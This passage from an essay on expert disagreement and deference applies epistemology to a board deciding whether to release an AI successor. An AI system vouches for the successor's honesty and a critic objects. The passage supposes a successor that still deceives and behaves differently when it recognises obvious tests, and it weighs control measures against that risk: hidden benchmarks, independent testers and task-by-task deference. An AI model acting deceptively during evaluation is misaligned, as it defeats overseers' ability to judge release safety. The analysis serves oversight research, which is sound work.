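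If B had no cues in its favour and stayed at 20%, the disagreement would lower A only to 52% and B to 14%, and A would have a 65% chance of being right about the test. B's objection could still be useful, because she can ask A to answer it and even a weak critic can point out a real mistake.

Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, argues that when specialists in one field disagree about the facts, outsiders should suspend judgement, because the experts cancel one another out for the moment. Watson's example is giving the COVID-19 vaccine to children aged 12 to 15, which the US Centers for Disease Control recommended and a British expert committee did not. Watson adds that outsiders shouldn't ask another group of non-experts to break the tie. This advice fits the case where A and B have equal support, but it goes too far if there is much better independent evidence that one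 of them is reliable.

Watson also describes apparent disagreements of this kind in which the two sides are answering different questions. The British government authorised the vaccine a few days after its committee's advice, having also considered the harm to children of missing school. A and B disagree about what a test shows. Whether the company should accept the remaining risk is a separate question. Neither A nor B has special authority on it, and the board has to answer it even if A is right about the test.

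### Can a novice use these cues at all?

Perhaps the board member shouldn't be weighing these cues. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that credentials, agreement and freedom from bias are real signs of reliability that people use all the time. But he argues that they can't settle a long-running dispute, because applying them properly takes expertise. Both sides can usually find people with excellent credentials, and each accuses the other of bias. Agreement counts only if the experts are independent enough, and outsiders can't tell how independent that is. Some deference is appropriate, as when a biologist relies on evolutionary theory without being an expert on it, but the right amount differs from one field to another.

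Levy compares the novice to an epistemic trespasser, an expert who passes judgement in someone else's field. Trespassers are usually unreliable, and the novice has less training than they do, so once she realises she is doing the same thing, she has a reason to distrust her own verdict. Levy thinks people use the cues to extend trust they already have. Climate sceptics also respond to credentials, but to those from people and institutions they trust. Similarly, a board member who already trusts A's developer will trust its test, its endorsers and finally A.

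Guerrero is also pessimistic about what outsiders can do alone. He distinguishes four questions: whether someone is an expert, whether they are more expert than a rival, whether they are sincere, and whether a particular statement of theirs is likely to be true. Credentials help mainly with the first question and hardly at all with sincerity.

The objection is strongest against using the cues to justify following A. If a tester estimated the 20% for $s$ by giving the endorsers flawed reports, somebody had to decide which reports were flawed, and the board member is trusting that person's judgement. Even a good track record may not be evidence about the disputed point. Levy gives the example of a mechanic whose new brake pads work well, which is evidence that he can fit brake pads but not that the old ones needed replacing. A's improved honesty score has the same limitation.

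But she needs much less expertise to use the cues as reasons not to rely on A. She can see that ten copies of one model aren't ten independent reviewers without knowing how much alignment researchers should depend on one another. The developer can tell her whether the endorsers are copies of A, and who wrote and marked the test. Each answer can show her that a cue is weaker than it looked, which is how she got from 99.998% to 56%. Levy himself concedes that reminders to check such things are sometimes useful.

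A tester can also run A's endorsers on cases with known answers, which nobody could do with a whole scientific community. She must still trust someone, but it can be a tester with no stake in the release instead of A's developer, and a second tester can repeat the work.

Guerrero's remedy is a database, run by a neutral body, of experts' credentials, their records of success and any evidence of dishonesty. People who needed advice could draw experts from it at random, which would stop an interested party from picking the ones who agreed with it. A similar register of AI reviewers could include their results on flawed reports and would prevent A's developer from choosing nine friendly endorsers. But Guerrero concedes that his database would work less well where all the experts in a field may share a bias.

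Another test is easier for a novice to apply. Avitabile and Demichelis (2024) propose judging experts partly by whether they help laypeople inquire further or hinder them. The board member can check whether A's report describes a result that would prove it wrong, and whether B says what evidence would answer its objection. A fluent system could name such a result or such evidence without meaning much by it, so she should have someone look for what it names.

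### Choices short of full reliance

To rely fully on A, the board member would have to treat A as what Grundmann calls an epistemic authority, to whom a layperson defers regardless of her other reasons. She would then have to set B's objection aside. Lackey prefers to think of experts as advisers, whose opinions are strong evidence that a listener weighs with her other evidence. The board member can take that view of A, but she still has to vote on the release.

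Redwood Research describes an indifference point, at which deferring to an AI system looks as good as the best alternative. That point depends on the stakes. Suppose releasing a successor that still deceives would be 20 times as bad as delaying one that doesn't. Whoever decides on the release should then approve it only if the chance that the successor still deceives is below 1 in 21, or about 5%.

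Suppose she puts that chance at 2% if the honesty test supports A's conclusion and 40% if it doesn't. With A and B equally likely to be right about the test, the chance is 21%, far above the limit. Even if she had never heard of B and were certain that A was reliable, A would be wrong 10% of the time and the chance would be 5.8%. On these figures, no amount of evidence about A's general reliability would justify the release.

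She could suspend judgement about the test and vote to delay, but delay has drawbacks too, and the option may not last. Redwood Research warns that the alternatives to deferring get worse as time runs out, so the point of indifference between deferring and not deferring could eventually become extremely risky. A board under that pressure might reasonably act on a weaker case, even though the pressure wouldn't make A more reliable.

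She could also rely on A only for work that someone can check. Redwood Research expects this kind of task-by-task deference to matter well before anyone defers to AI systems on everything, and suggests that humans could keep the strategic decisions while AI systems do other work. A could keep proposing training methods, as long as someone else scored them on a benchmark hidden from A. It could also look for mistakes in B's argument that a person could then confirm. But it shouldn't decide the disputed question of whether the benchmark measures honesty.

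Her third option is to pay for another independent review. If the new reviewer endorsed A, the probability that A is reliable would reach 77%, not counting B's disagreement. Once she counted that disagreement, the chance that the successor still deceives would fall only from 21% to 17%.

She would do better to address B's objection directly by paying an outside team to compare the successor's behaviour inside and outside obvious tests. Suppose 95% of honest successors and 10% of deceptive ones would behave the same in both. If this successor did, the chance that it is deceptive would fall from 21% to under 3%, and she could vote for the release. Averaged over both possible results, the experiment would be worth up to about a third of the cost of an unnecessary delay.
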